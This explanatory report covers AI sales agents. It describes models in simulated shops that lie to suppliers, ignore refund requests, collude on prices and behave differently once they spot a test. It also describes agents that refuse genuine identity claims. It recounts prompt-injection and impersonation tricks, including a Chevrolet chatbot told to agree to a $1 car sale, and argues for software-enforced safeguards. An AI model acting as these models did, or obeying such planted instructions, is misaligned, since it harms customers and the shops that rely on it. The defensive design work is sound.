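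In those negotiations, the model is the customer, and several models have told the same kind of lies that people tell AI shopkeepers. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soft drink when it told another supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked its current supplier for but didn't get. The new supplier matched the invented quote. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its old supplier's prices. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its written reasoning showed that it had deliberately made up the number.

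Customers in the simulation also fared badly. In the competitive version, where several models run machines at the same location, Claude Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds across six runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655, about $109 a run, and still won. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring emails about refunds would save money and had no clear penalty. The totals don't show how many requests were justified, but this reasoning would apply to honest customers too. Opus 5.5 later refused refunds as well, and Grok 4.7 refused most of them.

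Some models also agreed with competitors to keep prices up, which makes customers pay more without anyone lying to them. Opus 5 proposed or joined such agreements in all six of its competitive games, even though it once identified price-fixing as a possible violation of US law. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it every time.

Newer models aren't always more honest. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Opus 4.8 no longer used the deceptive tactics of earlier Claude models, though it made less money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* then described a return to such tactics, including a lie to a supplier about a cheaper competing offer. A shop can't assume that a newer model will behave as well as the one it replaces.

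Models can earn high profits without misconduct, though. GPT-6 Astra earned more than any other model in Andon Labs' September results and never lied. Some of the other models' bad behaviour probably comes from the instructions, which make the final balance the only measure of success and don't mention treating customers fairly. An owner who gives a real AI shopkeeper the same single goal might see similar behaviour.

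Models may also behave differently in a simulation than in a real shop. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 as a test and recalled details from a research paper about it. The model suspected that customer complaints were test questions and that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up. It placed only small orders, bargained weakly and came 12th. A model that thinks its customers are imaginary may see less harm in refusing them refunds, or it may behave better because it suspects someone is watching.

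Other studies examine how AI sellers treat customers. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) gives customer-service assistants a sales goal, and in some versions tells them to hide it and write like a neutral adviser. In one example, an assistant told a car buyer that many customers in the same situation skip the extra inspection and feel great about their purchase. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) checks whether an agent pushes store credit without telling customers they can get a refund to their card. It records such omissions separately from false statements, because an agent can keep a customer from claiming a refund without saying anything untrue.

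## Whether a shop must honour what its AI agreed to

Most courts and regulators that have considered the question say a business is usually responsible for what its AI tells customers. But a customer who lied to get a price, or knew the price was a mistake, generally can't hold the shop to it. No court seems to have ruled on a case where a customer politely asks for a lower price and an AI with the power to set prices agrees.

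The law affects whether a trick is worth trying, because the gain g in the earlier model is worth something only if the bargain stands. If h is the chance that the shop honours the deal, a customer should ask when

p × h × g > c

If asking costs the customer $0.20 and has a 30% chance of getting $10 off, it is still worthwhile when h, the chance that the shop honours the deal, is above about 7%. Doubts about the law therefore do little to discourage small, easy requests. They matter more for something like a car, because the dealer can refuse to hand it over and the customer would then have to sue. A customer who gets a free snack already has it, so the shop would have to pursue the money.

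The table gives the likely results in countries whose law descends from England's, including Canada, Singapore and most of the United States.

| What the customer did | Likely result | How settled it is |
|---|---|---|
| Relied honestly on a false statement by the AI | The shop pays for the resulting loss | One small-claims decision in Canada, with little against it |
| Accepted a price they knew was a mistake | The shop need not sell | Settled for human sellers, less clear for AI |
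| Got the price by lying | The shop can cancel | Settled for human sellers, untested for AI |
| Asked politely, and the AI had power to agree | The sale probably stands | Untested |

### From a chat to a contract

A contract needs an offer, an acceptance, something of value from each side and an intention to be legally bound. English law usually treats a price on a shelf as an invitation to customers to make an offer, which the shop can refuse. An AI that writes "I can do $70, shall I put it through?" comes closer to making an offer itself, because the customer only has to say yes. Courts ask whether a reasonable person would take the words seriously, whatever the shop privately intended.

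A sale can bind a shop even if nobody there knows about it when it happens. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) relied on two English cases for this point in *Quoine v B2C2*, a dispute over automated cryptocurrency trades. In one, a judge explained that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by presenting it as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by putting money in. In the other, software issued insurance policies within limits the insurers had set, and the policies were binding even before the insurers knew about them.

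In both English cases, people had chosen the terms in advance. A language model can agree to terms that nobody at the shop has considered, which makes it easier for the shop to argue that it never consented.

### Whether the AI's words count as the shop's

An owner can forbid an employee to give discounts, but customers may not know about the ban. Lawyers therefore distinguish actual authority, which is what a business has allowed its agent to do, from apparent authority, which is what the business has led customers to reasonably believe the agent may do. In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa argues that courts should apply apparent authority to chatbots too, because customers cannot tell which of a chatbot's promises the business has authorised.

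In the best-known ruling on a chatbot's words, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, reasoned differently. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for a partial refund within a week. Air Canada refused, though it admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

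Air Canada argued that it couldn't be held liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

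The decision was narrower than Fortune (2024) suggested when it described Air Canada as being forced to honour an unauthorised discount. The reduced fare was real, and the chatbot was wrong only about when passengers could claim it. Rivers awarded damages for negligent misrepresentation and didn't find that the chatbot had made a contract. Negligent misrepresentation means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money as a result. A customer promised a cheap coffee machine who hasn't yet spent anything may have no such loss to claim.

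The decision also carries little authority. One tribunal member decided a small claim on written submissions, and the airline didn't provide the contract terms it relied on. Business Law Today notes that the ruling isn't a court decision. In a message to a legal mailing list titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial.

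A higher court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany, has since reached a similar conclusion. In May 2026, it ruled against Aesthetify, a company whose chatbot had falsely described its two managing doctors as specialists in aesthetic medicine or surgery. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party. The case concerned misleading advertising, not a sale. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the ruling as not final because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

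In the United Kingdom, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tells businesses they are responsible for an AI agent just as they are for an employee, even if another company supplied it. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) warns of fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. The guidance isn't legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* notes, and it doesn't explain when an AI's agreement to a price forms a contract.

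In 2025 California passed AB 316, which stops a business from arguing in its defence that its AI caused harm autonomously. The business can still dispute whether the AI caused the harm or whether the harm was foreseeable. As of June 2026, the law firm DLA Piper knew of no American ruling like the one in Moffatt.

A Chinese court, by contrast, found that a company wasn't bound by its chatbot's promise. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) describes a user who asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions. The chatbot gave wrong information about a campus, insisted it was right and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it wasn't. The user sued for 9,999 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled that an AI can't make a legally binding promise of its own, that this promise didn't express the company's will, and that the user couldn't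 reasonably rely on it.

That ruling may not protect a Chinese shop. The court found no evidence that the company had used the chatbot to convey a decision to pay compensation. A shop that lets an AI set prices is using it to make sales, so its customers have a better argument that the AI expresses the shop's intentions.

### What two car dealers did

In December 2023, Chris Bakke told the chatbot of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a dealer in California, to agree with anything a customer said and to end each reply by calling it a legally binding offer. The chatbot then agreed to sell him a new Chevrolet Tahoe for $1 (AI Incident Database). The dealer took the chatbot down and didn't honour any of its offers, according to DailyAI's *Chevy dealer’s chatbot tricked into selling car for $1* (2023).

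The chatbot's statement that the offer was legally binding wouldn't have helped Bakke much in court, because he had dictated the phrase himself. Also, no reasonable person would have believed the dealer meant to sell a new car for a dollar.

Zack Giacomelli had a much stronger case against BMW Toronto in June 2026. He wanted to sell his 2021 BMW back to the dealer and texted with "Quinn", not knowing it was an AI. Quinn offered C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on his car loan. According to The Autopian, he then asked for C$28,000, and Quinn replied that this "sounds reasonable" and suggested he come in that afternoon. An employee soon phoned to withdraw the offer.

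The dealer valued the car at about C$20,000 and explained that the AI had mistaken the loan balance for the price to pay, according to Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price*. After the broadcaster CBC asked about the case, the dealer reinstated the first offer and Giacomelli accepted. The dealer also planned to have only human employees present such offers and to tell customers when they were talking to an AI.

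Neither dispute seems to have reached a court, so the dealers' responses don't show what the law required. Giacomelli hadn't lied, and a seller who hadn't seen the dealer's valuation could believe that it would pay 36% more than that. But his request for C$28,000 would have complicated a lawsuit. A counteroffer normally ends the original offer, so a court would have had to decide whether "sounds reasonable" counted as accepting the higher price.

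### Prices the customer knows are wrong

The English case *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939) is the classic ruling on accepting an offer that the buyer must have known was a mistake. A London firm had discussed selling hare skins at a price per piece, but its written offer gave prices per pound. This made the winter skins about 3 pence each, though the firm had earlier quoted 10 pence. Hartog accepted and sued when the firm wouldn't deliver. The judge dismissed the claim because he found that Hartog must have known about the mistake.

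A later case shows how courts work out what a buyer knew. In January 2003, an employee testing a template accidentally cut the price of a laser printer on a Singapore website from S$3,854 to S$66. Before the seller noticed, 784 people had ordered 4,086 printers. Six of them sued, including a lawyer and several people with accounting degrees. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2005) quotes one buyer's chat with a friend, who suggested the price was a mistake. The buyer hoped the seller hadn't noticed yet and later ordered 100 printers.

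Several of the buyers had looked up the printer's usual price before ordering, which counted against them because it showed they knew how far the offer was below the market price. The High Court held their orders void. An AI shopkeeper's chat records could provide similar evidence, for instance if a customer mentions that the same product costs ten times as much elsewhere.

Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side actually knew that the other was mistaken about a term, and deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowing. If the buyer didn't know but a reasonable person would have, a court can set the contract aside only if the buyer also behaved unconscionably.

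*Quoine* makes this defence less certain for automated sellers. In April 2017, a fault on the Quoine cryptocurrency exchange caused its software to buy ether for some customers at about 250 times the market rate, Asia Law Network reports. The seller was a trading program owned by another company, B2C2. Quoine reversed the trades, and most of the judges held it liable for doing so, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020).

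The majority reasoned that the buyers weren't mistaken about the price, because both programs had produced it as they were programmed to. The buyers had only wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, and a wrong assumption about the circumstances isn't enough to make a contract void.

The same reasoning could apply to a shop whose AI sells an $80 coffee machine for $8. A customer could argue that the AI did choose $8, and that the shop's only mistake was trusting it to bargain sensibly. The shop would reply that it never meant to sell at that price and that the customer knew it. A court might well prefer the shop's argument because the customer, unlike B2C2, had a chance to notice the error, but *Quoine* doesn't settle the question.

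Because programs don't know things in the legal sense, the Singapore court looked at what B2C2's programmer knew, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. It limited this approach to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, but language models often don't. When a customer types to an AI shopkeeper, a court can ask what the customer knew. Knowledge would be harder to establish if the customer had sent an AI buyer such as Qwen. If a court extended the *Quoine* test to AI buyers, someone who told one to look for pricing errors would be in a weaker position than someone who just asked for the best price.

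### Lies and planted instructions

A customer's lie can give a shop grounds to cancel a sale even when the price isn't suspicious. In another exchange with the Watsonville chatbot, Colin Fraser posed as a manager at the dealership and told it what deal to offer. The Decoder reports that he got the price of a used Chevrolet Trax down from $18,633 to $17,300, with extras that included a weekend at a resort. An honest customer might have haggled the same 7% off, so the dealer would have had trouble arguing that the price alone was an obvious mistake. Fraser's false claim to be a manager would have been a better reason to cancel.

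The kind of lie can matter if the customer has already resold the goods. In *Morrisson v Robertson*, a Scottish case from 1907, a man got two cows on credit by pretending to be the son and agent of someone with good credit, then sold them. The court held that he and the owner never had a contract, so the owner could recover the cows from the second buyer. If the lie isn't about identity, the contract usually stands until the deceived seller cancels it, and by then an honest buyer may own the goods.

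A court would have good reason to reject a customer's argument that a machine can't be deceived, because accepting it would let customers lie freely to any automated seller. The rulings described here don't address that argument. Bakke, however, gave the chatbot an instruction rather than a false fact, so the stronger objection to his bargain is that he knew the dealer hadn't agreed to it.

### When the customer only asked

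Robert Brown of Utah haggled with a home warranty company over a failing air conditioner. He didn't lie or claim any authority. He turned down an offer that would have cost him $1,800 and asked in the company's online chat for the maximum payout of $3,000. The chat agent agreed. When the money didn't arrive, he learned that he had been chatting with an AI and that the company wouldn't pay, according to KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise*. The company paid after a KSL reporter contacted it.

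Katie Hass, who runs Utah's Division of Consumer Protection, told KSL that "the chatbot did it" would not excuse deceptive practices. Her view isn't a ruling, and the division didn't investigate Brown's case. Brown and Giacomelli got their money only after journalists stepped in, so for a customer without publicity, the chance h may depend more on how stubborn the company is than on the law.

In February 2026, someone posted on Reddit that a customer of a small British business had spent an hour persuading its chatbot to create a discount and raise it to 80%. According to Hinojosa, the checkout rejected the discount code, but the customer then paid a deposit on a large order and pasted the code into the order comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. Hinojosa thinks businesses should generally be held to promises their chatbots make, but apparent authority protects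 customers only if they reasonably believe the chatbot is authorised to make the promise, and this customer had seen the code fail.

The British owner hadn't given the chatbot any power over prices. An owner who lets an AI set prices can't easily claim that it lacked authority to offer one. A human clerk allowed to set prices could commit the shop to a 10% discount, and the rulings from British Columbia and Hamm give no reason to treat an AI more leniently. A shop could reduce the risk by stating clearly that orders don't bind it until it confirms them.

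Without such a term, the shop would have to argue that the price was an obvious mistake, which is harder to do with an ordinary discount. Suppose the AI sells the coffee machine, which cost the shop $50, for $45. The customer doesn't know what the shop paid, and shops sometimes sell below cost to clear old stock. So the law of mistake may save a dealer from having to sell a car for a dollar but still not help a shop whose AI discounts every sale slightly too much.

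## How to build a sales system that holds its prices

An AI shopkeeper holds its prices most reliably when the language model talks to customers and ordinary software controls which discounts and other concessions they get. If a customer then tricks or pressures the model into agreeing to a lower price, what the customer pays doesn't change. This works well for rules that software can check against the shop's records, such as a price floor, and less well for rules that depend on judging what a customer says.

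David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models are "inherently confusable" about whose instructions to follow, and that training or filters can only make an attack less likely to work. He recommends limiting the system's actions with safeguards that don't use a language model. A simple rule is to give a model handling someone's message only that person's powers. A customer can ask for a lower price but can't set one, so a model handling the customer's message should only be able to request a lower price.

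### One request, step by step

Suppose an item costs the shop $6 and lists at $10. The owner wants to keep at least 25% of the selling price after paying for the goods, so the price floor is

cost / (1 − minimum margin) = $6 / 0.75 = $8

A customer writes that he works for the shop and wants the 25% staff discount, which would make the price $7.50. The system handles the request in five steps:

1. The model turns the message into a request for a staff discount on that item. It has no command for setting a price.
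2. Software looks up the item's price, cost and floor in the shop's records.
3. Software checks whether the customer has signed in with a staff account. It ignores anything the conversation contains about this, and the model can't change the sign-in record.
4. Software calculates the price and sends it to the model with the reason.
5. The model explains the result, and the checkout charges the price that the software recorded.

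| Situation | Calculation | Customer pays | Shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No staff sign-in | No staff discount | $10 | $4 |
| Staff sign-in | $7.50, raised to the floor | $8 | $2 |
| Staff sign-in, and a manager lowers the floor for this sale | $7.50 | $7.50 | $1.50 |

The price stays at $10 unless the customer signs in as an employee, even if the model accepts their story. Signing in takes a real employee only a few seconds.

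The second row shows a fault in the shop's policy. The shop promises staff 25% off, but the floor allows only 20%, so an employee charged $8 could fairly complain. The owner should fix this before opening, either by setting a staff floor of $7.50 or by lowering the promised discount to 20%.

The model's words still matter, because a shop may be responsible for what its AI tells customers. *LoMASA* (Liu and Du, 2026) describes a system that prepares price quotes for business customers. Its software compared every number in a draft message with the numbers it had calculated, and none of 100 drafts contained a number that didn't belong. This check can't catch a promise without numbers, such as a free replacement, so a language model also looked for replies that promised too much.

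Someone also has to turn the shop's written policy into rules that software can apply. *Natural-Language Policies to Executable Decisions* (2026) describes a travel-pricing system in which language models extract information and choose from fixed options, while ordinary software does all the arithmetic. The system blocks any set of rules that fails its checks, and staff can correct mistakes at three stages. A model can therefore help write the rules without being able to put faulty ones into use.

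### Why a written instruction isn't enough

Models often break rules they can state correctly, so instructing one never to sell below $8 may not be enough. Qin and Zhao (2026), in *R2A-Sales*, tested eight models as sales agents, first with single questions about a company's rules and then in simulated conversations where the same rules applied. The models answered 90% to 99% of the questions correctly but brought only 3% to 17% of the conversations to a safe end without breaking a serious rule.

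The gap overstates the effect of pressure, because a conversation could also fail by not reaching a proper end. An AI also identified many of the violations, and the researchers published no comparison with human judgement. Still, they tried four sets of extra instructions on one small model, and none clearly improved the results. In most of the failed conversations, the agent kept pursuing the sale after the customer had set a limit. Instructions alone may therefore protect customers as poorly as they protect the shop.

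Software can enforce a price floor much more reliably. In *Organizational Control Layer*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated 50 difficult buyers who could pay up to 120, facing a seller that opened at 180 and had a floor of 90. Without outside control, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini reached a deal in 47 of the 50 negotiations, but in only 6 without breaking a rule. When software checked and corrected each proposal before it took effect, that number rose from 6 to 48, and no forbidden proposal got through.

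Replacing forbidden proposals worked better than only blocking them. In a separate test with another model, software that only blocked them led to valid deals 60% of the time. Software that replaced them with permitted ones raised this to 94% and cut the average negotiation from 8.5 rounds to 3.1. But when the model proposed a price below the minimum of 90, the software offered 90 to a buyer who might have paid 120. A shop could have its software repeat the last offer instead, although the researchers didn't test this.

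Software can also decide how the price moves above the floor. Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, designed a system for brokers who buy transport, in which a formula sets every offer and a language model at most puts it into words. A shop that starts at list price L and has a floor F could use the reverse of the basic formula:

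price in round t = L − (L − F) × (t / T)^(1/β)

T is the last round, and a smaller β makes the seller hold out longer. With L = $10, F = $8, T = 4 and β = 0.5, the seller would offer $9.88, $9.50, $8.88 and finally $8.

In simulations, the broker's formula did about as well as a fairly small language model that chose its own offers. On completed deals, the formula saved 69% of the gap between the highest and lowest prices, and the model saved 64%. But the model completed 70% of its negotiations and the formula 64%, so the average saving per attempt was about 45% for the model and 44% for the formula. The formula was far more consistent. It never made an offer worse than its previous one, whereas the model did so an average of 2.6 times per negotiation.

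The formula doesn't take messages as input, so their wording can't change the price. But a shop that used it would give a lower price to anyone who asked four times, including an AI buyer, which doesn't get tired of asking. The shop might do better to give a discount in return for something it values, such as the customer buying two.

Software checks help less when a rule depends on the conversation. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as retail assistants with simulated customers who pressed for things the shop's written policy forbade. The assistants failed in 28% to 48% of cases, either by doing something forbidden or by not completing a permitted alternative. Checks in ordinary software lowered the average failure rate from 39% to 31%, and a second language model acting as a checker lowered it to 30%. On a score that also required assistants to serve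 honest customers, the software checks raised results by 8.6 points and the second model by only 2.0.

The software could check the shop's records and the details of each proposed action, but it couldn't detect a violation that was evident only from the dialogue. Owners can therefore make a system safer by rewriting vague policies in terms of things the shop records. For example, "loyal customers get 10% off" lets customers make up a story about their loyalty. If the policy is instead "customers with three paid orders in the past year get 10% off," the software can check the order history.

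### Checking who is asking, and how often

A model that can't check an identity may reject true claims as well as false ones. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes AI agents that recognised an email as social engineering and refused to comply. But they could check identities only through platforms that an impostor might have taken over, and they never seriously considered that the claim might be genuine.

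A check outside the chat can confirm true claims as well as expose false ones. Staff can sign in, and a manager who promises a customer a discount can issue a code on the spot. The cashier in the earlier coffee-machine example would then not have had to make a judgment. A sign-in proves only that someone has access to an account, so a shop may also want a monthly limit on staff discounts in case employees lend their accounts to friends.

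Each permission should cover only one request. Hashemi Rad and colleagues found that assistants failed 56% of the time when the customer had first made an unrelated honest request in the same conversation, compared with 39% without one. Resending the full policy to two of the models before the second request made no difference. The researchers think the honest request builds trust, as it might with a human clerk. If software looks up each new request in the shop's records, the customer's earlier good behaviour doesn't affect the result.

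With fixed rules, customers also gain little by asking again, because the software always gives the same answer for the same facts.

The system still needs to keep ordinary records of the offers it has made, the one-time discounts customers have used, and the exceptions a person has approved. It shouldn't rely on a summary written by the model, which could turn "the customer claimed to be staff" into "the customer is staff" and carry the mistake into the next conversation.

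Limiting repeated price requests mainly saves staff time and computing costs. After three requests without new information, for instance, the system could stop discussing the price for a day but still sell at the posted price. This would stop an AI buyer from haggling for half an hour. Customers can get around such limits by opening new accounts, so a shop might allow a one-time discount per payment card rather than per account.

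### Limiting the money at risk

Even with a price floor, a shop can lose money if it places a special order for a customer who never pays. In the second phase of its office shop, Anthropic gave its AI, Claudius, a tool for creating payment links so it could collect payment before placing an order. Paying in advance moves the risk to the customer, so a shop that requires it should promise a refund if it can't deliver.

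Spending caps limit the damage from a bad purchase, but only if the payment system enforces them. The Wall Street Journal's machine approved the purchase of a PlayStation despite such a cap. In its own shop, Anthropic never gave Claudius direct access to payments, so a human had to be involved in every purchase.

A shop can also cap the total it gives away in discounts. If 300 customers copy a trick that gets them $2 off, the shop loses $600. With a daily limit of $100, the system would go back to posted prices after 50 of these discounts and alert a person, even if it hadn't recognised the trick.

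Some decisions, possibly most, should go to a person. In Liu and Du's simulated quotes, fixed rules sent 42.5% of 1,512 decisions to a manager. Another 19.5% went to a salesperson because the models' confidence was too low, and the system settled the remaining 38% by itself. On those decisions it was as accurate as fixed rules alone, and when costs changed the next day, 15 of its deals fell below the minimum margin, compared with 26 under fixed rules alone. But it also made 90 unnecessary referrals to the manager, about one in ten of the decisions that no fixed rule covered.

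Liu and Du measured the model's confidence by giving it multiple-choice questions and reading the probability it assigned to each answer. For the decision whether to commit to a deal, these probabilities differed from the model's accuracy by about 2 percentage points on average, compared with about 12 when the model stated its confidence in words. A shop therefore shouldn't use the model's stated confidence to decide what to refer to a person.

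The person who receives a referral needs the authority to decide and information that the model lacks, or the customer will tell the same story twice. Odd requests made just to reach a human, as at the drive-through, do little harm if the human also has a price limit.

### What helped Anthropic's shop

In the second phase of Anthropic's office shop, required procedures and better information seem to have helped most. Claudius had to research the price and delivery time of any new product a customer requested before giving a quote. This raised prices and lengthened waits, but Anthropic counts it among the most effective changes. Claudius also always had the purchase price of each item available, which made it easier to avoid selling below cost, as it had in the first phase.

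The effect of the supervising AI, Seymour Cash, is less clear. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of giveaways halved. But it still approved most requests for leniency, refunds tripled and store credits doubled. An example with invented numbers shows how a shop could lose more money even as its discounts fell:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts of $2 | 100, costing $200 | 20, costing $40 |
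| Refunds of $10 | 10, costing $100 | 30, costing $300 |
| Store credits of $10 | 10, costing $100 | 20, costing $200 |
| Total | $400 | $540 |

Some of the real refunds may have been deserved, but Anthropic suspects the shop may have started to make money in spite of Seymour Cash. An owner who tracks only discounts could easily miss a shift from discounts to refunds.

Seymour Cash also gave its pricing rules only in messages. It told Claudius not to price anything at a margin below 50%, yet the shop's branded hats sold at a loss of about 50% each, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Some of the hats may have sold before that order, but a minimum price in the checkout software would have prevented the losses either way.

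The shop made a profit every week from October 2025, The Decoder reports, but too much changed at once to tell why. Besides using newer models and firmer procedures, Anthropic had added customer records, a web browser and a separate AI for merchandise. To measure the effect of any one change, Anthropic would have needed to compare the shop with a similar one that lacked that change. The profits are also little evidence that the shop could resist fraud, since Anthropic added no new defences against manipulation and the journalists fooled both AIs with forged board minutes.

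### Posted prices or controlled bargaining

Some shops want their AI to bargain. Nibble, a British company founded in 2020, sells a chatbot that haggles within limits set by the shop. At the furniture seller Industry West, the limit varies by product, according to Digital Commerce 360. A customer who reaches a deal gets a personal code that expires within 48 hours, so it can't spread as the discount codes did in Anthropic's office. One customer wrote that she already owned four of the shop's bar stools and asked for a lower price on a fifth. The chatbot gave her a discount within its limit, so even if her story was false, the shop gave up no more than it had already decided to allow.

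At Industry West, 28% of customers who start to bargain reach an agreement and 11% of those buy, so 1,000 attempts lead to about 31 sales. The average agreed discount is below the 20% that the shop offers new customers for an email address. These figures come from the shop, and there is no comparison group, so it's unclear how many of the 31 buyers would have paid full price.

Nibble also seems to have resisted tricks. *To get a discount from this mattress company, you have to negotiate* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) describes an engineer who told the chatbot to ignore its instructions and sell him a £940 mattress for £500. It refused, and he paid £870. After he posted about this, other people tried to trick it, and one of Nibble's founders said none succeeded. One shopper who haggled hard got the price down to £862. As customers compare results, they may all come to expect the lowest price, and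 listing that price would then be faster than having them negotiate for it.

Haggling with a chatbot can also annoy customers. 404 Media's *AI Hell Is Begging a Chatbot for a $5 Discount* ranks Nibble among the worst uses of chatbots its reporter had seen.

No recent independent trial of Nibble seems to exist. Nibble now charges $499 a month, according to its listing in an online store for shop software, and promotes itself for sales to businesses, expensive items such as furniture, and resale. It used to charge 2% of the sales it brought in, so a shop would have paid $499 on about $25,000 of those sales a month. The new price makes little sense for a shop that sells a few cheap items.

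Bargaining raises profit only if the new buyers it brings in make up for the discounts it gives to people who would have paid full price. If the item that costs $6 and lists at $10 sells for $8, the seller gains $2 from a customer who would otherwise have left but loses $2 on one who would have paid $10. At these prices, bargaining must bring in more than one new buyer for every existing buyer who learns to haggle. AI buyers make that harder to achieve because they let everyone haggle without effort, and a seller that can commit to a fixed price often does better anyway.

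Posted prices are usually better for cheap everyday goods, and they don't penalise customers who dislike asking for a discount. Bargaining makes more sense for used goods, old stock and large business orders, where customers differ widely in what they will pay. A shop can also publish the conditions for a discount, such as 10% off for buying two, and let the model explain them. Everyone who meets the conditions then pays the same price.

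### Fair and firm, or eager to please

When software sets the price, the owner can make the model friendlier without making it more generous. How hard the system should bargain is a separate choice. The best evidence on it comes from three procurement experiments from Maastricht, reported in *Brave new procurement deals* (Herold, Heller and colleagues, 2025). Business students and professional negotiators played suppliers, and a chatbot based on ChatGPT played the buyer.

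A chatbot instructed to compete got larger discounts and better payment terms from suppliers, and finished negotiating sooner, than one instructed to collaborate. The collaborative chatbot won more trust, and suppliers were more satisfied and more eager to deal with it again. Suppliers tended to match the competitive chatbot's style, using more insistent and intimidating language.

The chatbot was a buyer, but a shop probably faces a similar choice. Suppose a competitive seller makes $3 a sale and its customers buy three times on average, while a collaborative seller makes $2 a sale and its customers buy five times. The competitive seller earns $9 per customer and the collaborative one earns $10. A shop that sells mattresses, which people rarely buy, has less to gain from trust than one that sells coffee.

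A seller can be warm without giving way. MIT Sloan (2026) reports that friendly, empathic AI negotiators consistently got better outcomes in a negotiation competition. The finding is a correlation and may not carry over fully to human customers, but it fits the earlier experiment in which people cooperated more with a fair model than with one that always gave way.

In the staff-discount example, a fair and firm reply could be: "The price is $10. I can apply the staff discount as soon as you sign in." This gives the true reason for withholding the discount and shows an honest employee how to get it. Explaining how the shop checks claims may also discourage lies.

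The owner should also avoid making profit the model's only goal, because some models in simulated shops lied and withheld refunds when given that goal. When Qin and Zhao told one small model to help customers neutrally instead of pursuing a sale, it broke a serious rule in 54% of conversations, down from 68%.

### The cost of suspicion

Checks that rely on judgement also stop honest customers. Suppose 1,000 customers claim a discount and 50 of them are lying. A check that catches 80% of the false claims and rejects 10% of the honest ones turns away 40 cheats and 95 honest customers, so about 70% of the people it rejects are telling the truth.

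If a successful false claim costs the shop L and turning away an honest customer costs it H, the check is worthwhile when

40 × L > 95 × H, or L > 2.4 × H

For a $2 discount, the check saves the shop money only if each honest customer it turns away costs the shop less than about $0.84. Each one who leaves costs the shop the $2 profit on an $8 sale, and perhaps later purchases too. The same check could be worthwhile for a $400 refund.

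It also looks much better if cheating is common. If 30% of the claims were false, it would stop 240 cheats and turn away 70 honest customers. A shop therefore needs to estimate how many of its customers lie before it decides how strict to be.

When a claim looks suspicious, the system can ask for an order number or pass the customer to a person instead of refusing. At three minutes each, staff could handle all 135 flagged customers in less than seven hours, and most of the 95 honest ones would get their discount.

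Extra rules can do more harm than good. Shi and colleagues had their system propose new rules based on its own failures, and only three of 26 kinds passed their tests. With those three kinds in place, the seller broke a rule in 31% of negotiations with hostile buyers, down from 57%. Using all 26 kinds lowered this only to 29%, and wrongly blocked something in 6 of 45 negotiations with honest buyers. The three kinds that passed blocked nothing in those 45 negotiations.

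### Testing before and after launch

Testing should start with the pricing software alone. A tester can confirm that the software refuses a price of $7.99 for the $10 item and accepts $8.00. The tester can then combine discounts. A 25% staff discount and a 10% coupon would together lower the price to $6.75, so the floor has to apply to the final price.

The tester should then assume that a customer has taken complete control of the model. David C warns that a successful attacker can do anything that direct access to the model's tools would allow, so the shop should give the tester that access and see how much damage is possible. If the tester can do more damage than the shop can accept, the model has too much power, however well it behaves in conversation.

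Tests of the whole system should pair every false claim with a true one that uses the same words and has a record to support it. They should include long conversations, new conversations started after a refusal, and forbidden requests that follow honest ones. They should also measure what the checkout did, because a model's output can describe something that never happened. Qin and Zhao counted an agent's claimed action only if a separate record confirmed it.

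A sales system can pass every test and still have a fairly high failure rate. If n independent tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 tests without a failure, the rate could still be 1%, and lowering that upper bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. Testing 300 rewordings of one story provides much less assurance than testing 300 different stories, because the rewordings aren't independent.

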